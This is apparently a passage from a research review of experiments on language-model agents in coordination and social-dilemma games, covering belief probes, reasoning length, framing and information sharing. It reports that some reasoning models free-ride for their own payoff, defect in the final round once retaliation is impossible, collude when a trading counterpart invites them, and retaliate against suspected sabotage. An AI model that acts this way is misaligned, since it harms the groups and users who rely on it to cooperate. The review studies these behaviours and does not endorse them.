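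Sobotka and colleagues compared these correct changes with the changes in the estimates the probe read from the models. In early rounds, these internal estimates moved by about the right amount and followed Bayes' rule much better than the models' answers in words. Later they moved too little. The correlation between actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. This may be because the models keep something like a running average of the opponent's moves, which each new move changes less than the one before. An agent that updates this way would be slow to abandon an early mistake about its partner.

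Written reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in repeated prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. The model played 250 games, 50 against each of five kinds of programmed opponent. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which kind of opponent it was facing.

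When the opponent always cooperated, reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 88%. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, reasoning raised it only from 49% to 51%, and the probability of cooperating, the best move, fell from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in the same reasoning. In one round, it had settled on tit-for-tat by about the fiftieth sentence, then reread one of its own old defections and abandoned the correct answer within a few sentences.

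The model's own moves made the opponent harder to recognise. When the model defected, a tit-for-tat opponent defected in return, which led to long runs of mutual defection. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average probability it assigned to the opponent playing tit-for-tat fell from 56% to 43%, and its own probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. The prompt showed only the ten most recent rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is retaliating or always defects. Some of the model's wrong answers were therefore reasonable given the rounds it was shown.

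A model could have tested whether its opponent would return to cooperation by cooperating for two rounds, at little expected loss. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round, mutual defection earned 1 and cooperating alone earned 0, and the prompt gave a 70% chance of another round each time. Against tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation would have earned an average of 7 points over the rest of the game, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. Against an opponent that always defects, the two-round test would have lost 1.7 points on average. A model that thought both kinds of opponent equally likely should have tried cooperating. Anthropic's three copies, which took each other's changes for sabotage and retaliated, may have been in a similar loop.

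Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, makes the broader claim that LLM agents pick a level of strategic reasoning suited to the type of game and keep it throughout, without revising their beliefs about the other players. Teo tested 360 combinations of settings on Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In one game, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread out. The other was a public goods game, a social dilemma in which four players each have 20 tokens per round and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

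The larger models could respond to others' contributions when asked directly. When Teo gave the 32-billion-parameter model different figures for the others' average contribution, it raised its own by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from them, much as people do. But it generally kept contributing even in a round the prompt identified as the last, when nobody could reward or punish it afterwards.

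However, steady contributions are weak evidence that the models don't revise their beliefs. People cut their contributions partly because they discover that others are giving little. Four copies of a model that all give similar amounts won't discover this, so even agents that revised their beliefs perfectly might carry on as before. Steady contributions are also better for the group than falling ones. Teo measured behaviour in only one model family, and notes that frontier models in another study did defect in the last round. Sobotka and colleagues have stronger evidence on updating, because they compared each change in belief with the change the evidence justified.

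### Failing to act on a correct belief

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to the opponent's strategy that the probe had read from each model, then compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The calculated reply was better in about 95% of 1,000 games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it achieved 96% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed. The same gap appeared when they used the beliefs the models had stated in words, so the models were also failing to act on their own answers.

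A preference for the letter A was part of the cause. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less decisive when the best reply was B. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed many of the models' moves, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

The models were told to answer with only a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing before they moved. The gap is probably smaller in agents that can. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two possible moves but returned in games with three. The payoffs were random and the opponents never reacted, so few of these games were coordination problems.

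In many of the failed coordination games that Rocca and colleagues studied, the reasoning contained no mistake about what either player knew, but the players still chose different words. Das and Dube's model, which could reason at length, usually cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent when it had identified the strategy correctly. But its good moves didn't always depend on a correct belief. It recognised a random opponent only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best move, defection, an average probability of 87% because it tended to defect when unsure. A test that recorded only its moves would have overestimated how well it understood its opponent.

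### Whether "belief" is the right word

Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense of an estimate of something hidden that matters for a decision. They set up the games, so they know the true value and can check the estimate against it. They argue that a linear probe is a fair way to find this estimate because a model's later layers also begin by taking linear combinations of the same activations, so whatever the probe can read is available to the model too. "Belief" is a fair word under this definition, which doesn't require the model to be convinced of anything.

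But a belief, in ordinary use, guides action, and information can be available without doing so. A traveller who hasn't read the timetable in her bag has no belief about when her train leaves. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the information detected by the probe influenced the models' choices. They altered the models' internal numbers so that the probe would indicate a different opponent. In the games with moves A and B, this brought the models' choices closer to what they would have been against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the alteration had no more effect than chance. The probe may therefore be detecting information that the model barely uses. If so, the "belief–action gap" is a failure to turn information into a belief.

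Sobotka and colleagues reply that the model loses the same payoff whether it ignores a belief or never forms one, since in both cases it had accurate information and didn't use it. They are right about the loss, but the two explanations may call for different fixes. A model that ignores its belief needs a better way of choosing its move, whereas a model that never forms one needs to connect the information to its decision.

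Researchers can also go wrong when they infer an agent's beliefs from its words or actions. Inserting a multiple-choice question into a model's reasoning may lead it to make a classification it would not otherwise have made. But Das and Dube found that changes in the answers predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse, which is some evidence that the answers reflect what drives the decision. Liu and colleagues found that three rules for estimating how likely others were to join a stag hunt predicted agents' choices about equally well, and they warn that predicting an agent's choices accurately doesn't show that the agent holds the estimate. Das and Dube suggest a more direct test in which researchers suppress particular concepts inside the model at the moment a wrong belief becomes settled and see whether the model then recovers.

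## Experiments on whether more reasoning helps agents coordinate

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how long it should be. The reasoning generally helps with mathematics and programming, where the correct answer is the same whatever anyone else does. When agents have to coordinate, each one's best choice depends on what the others choose, and several experiments have found that more reasoning left groups no better off or made them worse off.

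"Overthinking" can mean three largely unrelated things here. An agent can reason itself out of an answer that everyone would have found obvious. It can think too many steps ahead when predicting what the others will do, or exactly as many steps as they do, so that they all make the same adjustment. It can also correctly conclude that it gains by acting against the group's interest. Better reasoning won't prevent this third failure, because the agent has made no mistake.

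### Reasoning past the obvious answer

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on focal points. It used multiple-choice questions that economists had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Two players who can't communicate earn points only if they choose the same time. Matching on any of the five times earns the same number of points, but most people choose Saturday night.

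The coordination index is the probability that two members of the group, drawn at random, chose the same option. Suppose ten players answer the question, which has five options, and six choose Saturday night, three Friday lunchtime and one Monday morning. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one player and then another. Both players chose Saturday night in 6 × 5 = 30 of them and Friday lunchtime in 3 × 2 = 6, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index, here 2.0. Random choice would score about 1, and perfect agreement would score 5.

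The models often matched or beat people. On the Amsterdam questions, people who had to match a partner scored 1.85 on average, a group of Llama models 2.24 and a group of Qwen models 1.92. But when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. One of those questions offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People scored 1.46 when they just picked a prize, 3.58 when they had to guess a partner's choice and 4.33 when they had to match it, mostly by choosing money. The models scored 2.80, 1.89 and 2.71 in the same three tasks, so thinking about a partner didn't help them.

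To test the effect of reasoning directly, Aharon and colleagues used GPT-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with low, medium and high reasoning settings. Higher settings did not clearly improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications, then chose by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in the list. That rule would work if both players saw the same list, but the experimenters shuffled the options, so the players' first options could differ.

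Another Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing what a partner would say most often chose 2000, which stands out from the others. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the prompt placed both players in Nottingham, the larger GPT-oss model on its high setting often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league. A local partner might well think of the club, but Forest also won the European Cup in 1979 and 1980, so that partner would have three years to choose from instead of the single year that stands out.

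The prompt that led to this answer was also the best remedy Aharon and colleagues found. They told the model that it and its partner were from the city and asked it to choose what someone from there would like. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or outscored people on both sets of questions. On the question about times of the week, their score rose to 4.74 out of 5 because nearly all chose Saturday night. The prompt also helped when the researchers mixed GPT-oss answers with human ones. On the Nottingham questions, the mixed group had scored 0.87 below people alone, and the prompt reduced that gap to 0.49.

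The improvement doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because the new prompt changed both who the partner was and what to look for. The original prompt had described the partner as another language model. The new prompt also failed on a question about Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, where most people chose Florida. A different prompt, to choose the option least like the others, led the models to agree on Ontario, the only one in Canada. With that answer, they would have coordinated with one another but not with most human partners.

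Aharon and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only in the GPT-oss family, so the evidence for this kind of overthinking is narrow. They found the same pattern in a bargaining game, where two players silently divide discs on a board and lose points for each disc they both claim or both give away. When the models played against recorded human moves, the human side's average payoff was 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss model and 32.0 with the larger one, but it was almost the same at the low and high reasoning settings (24.9 and 24.6). *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), however, found that model size did not predict success when copies of a model played one-shot games without communicating.

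### Reasoning too many steps about others

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of steps in each agent's reasoning about its partner. In their simplest game, two Llama 3.3 70B agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds, and each earns 5 points when their choices differ. They see each other's previous choice, and the game begins as if both had just chosen the same option.

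A depth-0 agent reacts to the last round, so if both agents chose A, it switches to B. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two depth-1 agents scored 0 out of a possible 75 because each waited for the other to move. Two depth-0 agents also scored 0, because both switched every round and kept colliding, so deep reasoning was not in itself the problem. A depth-1 agent paired with a depth-0 or depth-2 agent scored the full 75. Success required the agents' depths to be one step apart. Similarly, level-k theory predicts that if everyone in a crowd reasons to the same depth, they will all go to the bar or all stay at home.

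The pattern held when two agents had to get past each other in a small grid. Pairs one step apart in reasoning depth usually took six to eight moves, while most other pairs reached the 30-move limit. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the simple game and made the model's output more random, two depth-1 agents averaged 54 points. The deadlock is therefore worst when there are few good options and the agents behave very consistently.

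Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from earlier moves. It scored at least 70 with any fixed partner, but two copies of it scored 0, presumably because they kept making the same adjustment at the same time. A second version avoided this problem by choosing among its estimates partly at random, and averaged 68 when paired with itself. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports that stronger models can also worsen the group's outcome when they share a limited resource.

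In some settings an agent doesn't need to think about others. In the sealed-bid auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, for example, bidders should bid what the item is worth to them. Prompting the agents to consider what the other bidders would do and whether that mattered raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. When the agents were prompted to consider what the others expected of them, the error was $3.87, an increase that chance could explain. The prompts encouraged plans like one by GPT-4o, which guessed that its rivals would bid $25 to $30 and offered $31 for an item worth $33 to it.

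Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in a matching procedure with four students and four schools, each with one place. The students rank the schools. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority there and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. A student does best by ranking the schools honestly, whatever the others do. Without extra prompting, the agents put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Asking them about others' actions raised this to 5.1%, asking about others' beliefs raised it to 9.1%, and prompting them to plan for a first rejection raised it to 7.8%. These errors can hurt other students too, because a student who ends up at the wrong school may displace somebody else.

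The belief prompts hurt Google's Gemma 3 most, raising its ranking errors from 2.6% to 14.3% when it was prompted to consider others' beliefs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was mostly unaffected. Its rankings improved slightly and its average bid hardly changed, but its individual bids moved further from the right amount when it was prompted to consider others' actions.

One prompt about other bidders, which stated that all rational bidders would converge, seems to have helped. The average error fell to $2.13, and the agents wrote less about their opponents. This suggests that the harm came from asking agents to predict others' actions rather than merely mentioning them. However, neither the harm nor the improvement passes a stricter test that treats each of the four models as a single observation.

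GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other newer models missed the right bid by an average of only three cents without any help. Long reasoning could still go wrong. When Zhu and colleagues described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay what they bid. This wording did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

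### Reasoning into self-interest

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. For each token an agent contributes in a group of seven, it gets back only about 0.23 (1.6/7), so it does best by keeping everything. Yet if all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Agents could also join a group that let members pay to reward or punish one another.

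None of the four models without built-in reasoning ever free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most, with an average of 18.7 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 5.4 and free-rode in 69% of its decisions. Its stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is true, but the prompt had not told the agents to maximise anything.

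*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Groups that included o1 cooperated less as the rounds went on and earned less in total. But both experiments compare models that differ in training as well as in reasoning, and either difference could explain the results.

OpenAI's o3-mini allows a closer comparison because its reasoning setting can be changed, and its results don't fit well with the idea that reasoning leads agents to free-ride. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 12.6 at the high one, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 because of punishment. Agents had another 20 tokens a round for rewards and punishments, so each would have earned 40 in a round where nobody contributed or punished. The contributions at the high setting should have raised that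 to about 47.5. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three. Punishment therefore destroyed more than ten tokens per agent per round, leaving the agents with less than if they had all done nothing. The high setting had only one run, so this result could be due to chance.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because it varied only the prompt. Copies of four open models played 50-round games, either answering at once or reasoning step by step first. In a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the three larger models always cooperated when they answered at once. With reasoning, Llama 3 70B almost always defected, which cut its payoff from 3 points a round to about 1.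 The two larger Qwen models also moved most of the way towards defection. However, the cooperation without reasoning depended heavily on what the options were called, so it wasn't a sign of deeper understanding.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested a game in which both players want to match but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. When the models answered immediately, most pairs chose the opera in nearly every round. With step-by-step reasoning, the player who preferred football began to choose it. For Llama 3 8B, the distance from perfect matching rose from 0.03 to 0.39, which is what would result if one player switched options in about 28% of rounds. Coordination also worsened slightly for two of the larger models, but it improved for Qwen2.5 32B, whose distance fell from 0.30 to 0.03. The opera was listed first, so the immediate answers may have matched only because both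 players tended to pick the first option, a habit that reasoning then disrupted.

Reasoning moved players in the prisoner's dilemma towards an equilibrium that was bad for both of them, but it moved most pairs in the opera game away from one that was good for both. More reasoning therefore doesn't simply make play more rational in the game theorist's sense. In both games, the models paid more attention to their own payoffs, and the group did worse as a result.

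Later work on newer models doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes agents selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning capability did. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as often as the ordinary version (26.5% and 28.5% of the time). Success in coordination games varied much less across models, from 62% to 85%.

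Reasoning may instead make cooperation more conditional. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to how their partner was playing than models without reasoning did. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A group of such agents could cooperate for a long time and then suddenly stop near a known deadline.

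### When predicting the partner helps

In some games, agents coordinate badly because they reason too little about their partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds of a game in which both players want to match but prefer different options. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, a fair arrangement that people often reach. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds.

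When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 what its partner would do next, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five. This is another case of an agent failing to act on a correct belief. When they changed the prompt so that GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round five. In an experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 matched its human partners' choices more often with this prompt than with the ordinary one, and the people earned more. In a prisoner's dilemma, the new prompt raised joint cooperation slightly but didn't change what people earned.

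Mu and colleagues' depth-1 agents also predicted their partner's move before acting, yet in the game with only two options, two of them together never scored a point. Akata and colleagues' program would have alternated whatever GPT-4 did, so a correct prediction stayed correct, but when both agents predict, each can invalidate the other's prediction by acting on its own prediction. Predicting first therefore helps most with a partner whose behaviour follows a visible pattern and doesn't depend much on what it expects the other agent to do. Two predictors need something to make them act differently, such as separate roles, a fixed order of moves or a random choice.

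When two players would both choose an obvious answer, such as Saturday night, more reasoning can only confirm that choice or lead one of them away from it. A new consideration, such as a prime number or a football title, helps only if the partner also thinks of it and gives it the same weight. But some focal points do take reasoning to find. In Rocca and colleagues' games, a player could see that the neutral word was the better choice only by considering what its partner didn't know.

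## Experiments on how wording changes joint outcomes

Rewording a choice can change what agents choose even when the consequences stay the same. In a group, this can determine whether a joint project gets enough participants. Agents that would have agreed after reading the same text can also disagree if they read different wordings.

### Two wordings of one vote

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a life-or-death vote to 82 models from 11 families. Each voter chooses between a safe option, which guarantees survival, and a cooperative option, which leads to survival only if enough others choose it too.

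In one version, the personal wording, "you" survive if you choose the safe option, but die if you choose the cooperative option and less than half of all people do the same. The other version, the group wording, describes what happens to everyone. If more than half choose the safe option, those who chose the cooperative one die, and if more than half choose the cooperative option, everyone survives. Each model answered each version 20 times, giving a single letter without seeing other answers. The models chose the cooperative option in 4.3% of trials under the personal wording and 68.8% under the group wording.

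In both versions, everyone survives if a majority cooperates, and only the cooperators die if a minority does. The versions differ only when exactly half cooperate. The personal wording implies that everyone survives in that case, but the group wording doesn't cover it. A tie is so unlikely in a vote of all humanity that this gap can't explain a difference of 64.5 percentage points. A more likely cause is that each version leaves the reader to infer something the other states outright. The personal wording states that the safe option is safe, and the group wording states that everyone survives if enough people cooperate.

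Suppose 1,000 agents vote at these rates. If they all read the personal wording, about 43 choose the cooperative option and die. If they all read the group wording, about 688 choose it and nobody dies. If half read each version, about 21 + 344 = 365 choose it, which is too few, and all 365 die, more than under either wording alone. Leaving out refusals raises the cooperative share in the mixed group from about 37% to about 40%, which is still too low.

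If an operator gradually replaced the personal wording with the group wording, deaths would rise with every batch of agents switched, until nearly half the population was dying. Deaths would drop to zero only once about 71% of agents had the group wording.

This calculation treats all 82 models as one population, but the model families differed widely. Mistral's models never chose the cooperative option under the personal wording and always chose it under the group wording, and Llama's went from 0% to 85%. Claude models refused in over a quarter of trials, but when they answered, they always chose the safe option under the personal wording and the cooperative one under the group wording. The GPT, Qwen and Grok families rose from below 10% to around 70%. Gemini reached only 38%, and DeepSeek went from 25% to 35%, a change that chance could explain. The group wording saves everyone in the pooled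 population, but a population of only Gemini models would lose more than a third of its members under that wording and nobody under the personal one.

The figures for each model family are rough because some families had only three models, and each model's 20 answers were probably much alike, since they were sampled with little randomness. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation makes agents more sensitive to wording, but they did not compare isolated agents with agents that could communicate.

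Under the group wording, 81% of answers without shown reasoning were cooperative, compared with 25% of answers that showed the model's reasoning. Under the personal wording, the shares were 5% and 0.3%. Wording mattered less among the answers with reasoning, but a 25% share under the group wording means the vote fails and a quarter of the population dies. The same models were not tested both ways, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

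Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal survey, used a third version with red and blue buttons, and its wording describes both outcomes for the whole population. Of the 49 models that answered, 25 pressed the cooperative button, just enough for a majority. If one of them had switched, the other 24 would have died in the scenario.

### Stories, numbers and the order of options

*GT-HarmBench* tests wording across a much larger set of situations. GPT-5.1 wrote the benchmark's 1,535 two-player scenarios from entries in a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, two rival defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each of fifteen models then played against a copy of itself.

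The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts, 80% in simple matching games and 77% in Chicken, where each player gains by standing firm if the other yields but both suffer badly if neither yields. Overall rates ranged from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. A model could also do well in one game and badly in another, as Gemini 3 Flash did with 85% in stag hunts and 18% in prisoner's dilemmas. Pairing different models lowered the average by six points, so tests that pair copies of the same model somewhat overstate how well mixed groups do.

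Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models more self-interested. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 points and equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points. Two people who read 30 of the stories without numbers agreed on the underlying game in 26, so the ranking of outcomes was already fairly clear. The share of best joint outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

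When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. Tests that use only payoff tables may therefore underestimate how often the same models would cooperate in a realistic setting.

Adding a story to a game doesn't always have a large effect. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost exactly as much as before. The free-riding rate of o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%, but they ran the new prompt only once per model. The prompt also kept the full payoff formula, which may have limited the story's effect.

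The order of the options affected results in matching games. With payoffs shown, the models in *GT-HarmBench* matched in 85% of cases, but shuffling the options lowered that rate by 10.5 points on average, which suggests that the models relied partly on an option's position in the list. The rate fell by only three to six points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they probably relied more on what the options meant.

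The researchers also tried to improve outcomes by adding text about an institution. Text about a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, text about a contract raised the rate at which both players stood firm from 6% to 38%, and text about an exchange of messages raised it to 26%. A player who expects the other to yield does best by standing firm, so if both players are assured that the other will yield, both stand firm and collide.

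### Suggested values, units and languages

Software often fills in a suggested value that an agent can keep or change. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, varied the sentence that accompanies such a value. In one game, four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. The group does best if each takes about 11.5, and the resource collapses if the total exceeds 92. The researchers sometimes filled in 26, a poor choice by any of their standards. If all four players kept it, the total would be 104 and the resource would collapse.

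GPT-5.4 had a 27% probability of answering 26 when the prompt called that value pre-selected and said the model could change it, and an 88% probability when the prompt called it pre-filled and said the model could keep it or choose another. If four such agents answer independently, the chance that all of them keep 26 rises from under 1% to about 60%. Some models were far less sensitive to the wording. GPT-5.1 answered 26 at least 92% of the time under all four wordings tested, and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did.

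On average, models were least likely to keep a suggested value when the prompt invited them to choose any number they preferred. But this invitation made them less likely to follow good suggestions as well as bad ones, and by as much. In another game, four players lose what they contribute unless the total is at least 60 tokens. Suggesting that each player contribute 15 would give them a useful focal point, but a prompt that encourages independence could lead them to ignore it.

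Multiplying every payoff by the same number can change how often language models cooperate. It should not affect an agent that cares only about payoffs, because each option is still as good relative to the others. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each. Copies of five models played at ten scales, from a hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest, ranging from 37% to 45%. The models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only about 15 percentage points.

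The largest changes came at the small scales, perhaps because payoffs below 1 are less common in the models' training data or because models process decimals differently. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated less when the prompt described them as cooperative than when it described them as selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when described as cooperative, but Qwen3 and Grok still cooperated less. Some models may have interpreted the word differently because the game's story was a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who talks, but that wouldn't explain why the effect depended on the size of the numbers.

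Han and colleagues ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, cooperation varied with scale about twice as much in some languages as in others. But the prompts were not perfect translations. The Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but asked the agent to maximise a reward, so the researchers don't attribute the differences to language alone. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), a smaller, earlier study of three models, compared English and Vietnamese and found that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

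### Mistake or reasonable reading of context

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines a robust agent as one whose choices don't change when the wording changes but the payoffs stay the same. From published results for three models, it estimates that stories about friends produce about 31 points more cooperation than stories about business. This difference counts as a lack of robustness under that definition, but it isn't clearly a mistake. People also expect more goodwill from a friend than from a business contact, and in a stag hunt that expectation is a good reason to risk cooperating, because the payoffs alone don't show what the partner is likely to do.

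The numerical version of the game also leaves out everyone who isn't playing. A story about autonomous weapons brings to mind civilians whose interests may not be included in either minister's payoffs. An agent that limits weapons in the story but defects when it sees only numbers could therefore be acting on the same values both times. A change of units can't justify different choices in this way, because it tells the agent nothing about its partner or anyone else. The order of a list is also a weak justification, unless the agent has reason to think its partner sees the same list.

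Wang and Zhang's vote is a harder case. Everyone survives if all choose the safe option or if a majority chooses the cooperative one. An agent that assumes the others have read the same text could reasonably treat the wording as a focal point and choose the option it makes more prominent. Most of the models' answers fit that policy under both wordings. The assumption is false in the mixed population, where 344 of the 365 agents that die would have survived if every agent had read the same wording as they did. An organisation can prevent this among its own agents by giving them all the same text, but it usually can't control what other organisations' agents read.

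### From single prompts to agents in use

Most of these experiments asked for a single decision, and several allowed no written reasoning before it. A deployed agent may have pages of instructions, a record of what others did and a chance to correct itself. Montero-Porras and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with people, after the researchers removed a suggested value, its effect wore off over repeated rounds. They tested only the models' first choices, so they can't tell whether the effect would also wear off with agents.

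Wording can still affect an agent's behavior in a longer task. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied an agent in a long trading simulation whose counterpart invited it to collude. Deliberate collusion isn't a coordination failure, but the experiment is relevant because it tested similar wording from two sources. When the counterpart framed its messages in terms of losses, the agent's rate of agreement rose from 20% to 80%. Similar wording in a memo from management had no clear effect, although that test was smaller.

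Montero-Porras and colleagues argue that a test with one fixed prompt measures the model and prompt together, so it can't certify the model alone. Tests of groups also need to vary the wording between members, since agents from different organisations will rarely have the same instructions. The 365 deaths in the mixed vote were calculated from separate answers, because Wang and Zhang's models never voted together or learned the result of a vote.

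## Experiments on what agents are told and what they tell each other

Anyone who sets up a group of agents has to decide what each agent can see of the others, such as their past actions, their goals or the facts they hold. Showing agents accurate information can in theory leave the group worse off, and recent experiments have found that this happens with LLM agents. In other experiments, agents did not share facts that their group needed, even when they gained nothing by staying silent.

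### Seeing what the others did

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games over a total of 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't send messages. By default, each agent saw only its own past results and a summary of the group's last round, such as how many agents had gone to a bar. The researchers then added one-way observation links, each of which let one agent see what another had done in earlier rounds, but not what it had earned. They tested seven levels, from no links to all 90 possible links.

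Ilami and Heydari describe the expected effect with a simple imitation equation. For one agent, it amounts to:

next action = (1 − η − κ) × own last action + κ × average last action of the agents it observes + η × target

Here κ is the strength of imitation, and η is how strongly feedback about the group pulls the agent towards some target. With κ = 0.3, η = 0.1 and a target of 10 tokens, an agent that gave 12 tokens last round and saw others give an average of 4 will now give 7.2 + 1.2 + 1 = 9.4 tokens. Among generous agents, the same rule would raise the contribution of an agent that had given little. More links therefore spread whatever the group is already doing, whether or not it is good for the group.

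The agents' choices broadly fitted this account. In a public goods game, an agent gave about 0.38 tokens more for each extra token that the agents it observed had given on average, but its contribution hardly changed with those of agents it couldn't see. In the bar game, a version of the El Farol problem, agents were less likely to make a choice they had seen others make.

In the public goods game, every token contributed returned half a token to each of the ten agents. The group's score, which weighted later rounds slightly less, was 9,299 with no links and 5,514 with all 90 links. These scores correspond to average contributions of about 13 and 6 tokens out of a possible 20.

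In the bar game, an agent earned 10 for going if fewer than seven went, lost 2 for going if seven or more went, and earned 1 for staying at home. The group scored 192 when agents saw only the attendance and 125 when they saw one another's choices. It would have scored 128 if every agent had always stayed at home, and 821 if exactly six had gone every time. The agents therefore coordinated badly even in the first case, and seeing one another's choices left them slightly worse off than if they had never gone.

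More visibility helped in games where copying benefited the group. In a search game, when one agent tried an unknown option, the others could learn that it had a high payoff, and the score rose from 1,823 to 2,031, close to the maximum. In a game where ten guesses had to add up to a hidden number, the total error fell by about a third. Links made no clear difference in a stag hunt, because the agents usually coordinated without them. The sixth game combined free-riding with coordination, since a shared project returned nothing until total contributions reached a threshold. Its score was lowest with all 90 links, but with 70 it was almost the same as with none.

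The pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and includes only one congestion game. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the payoffs after trial runs so that information could affect the results, so the effects may be larger than in a typical system. With a different model, imitation might also spread different habits. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, might have stayed generous if they had imitated one another.

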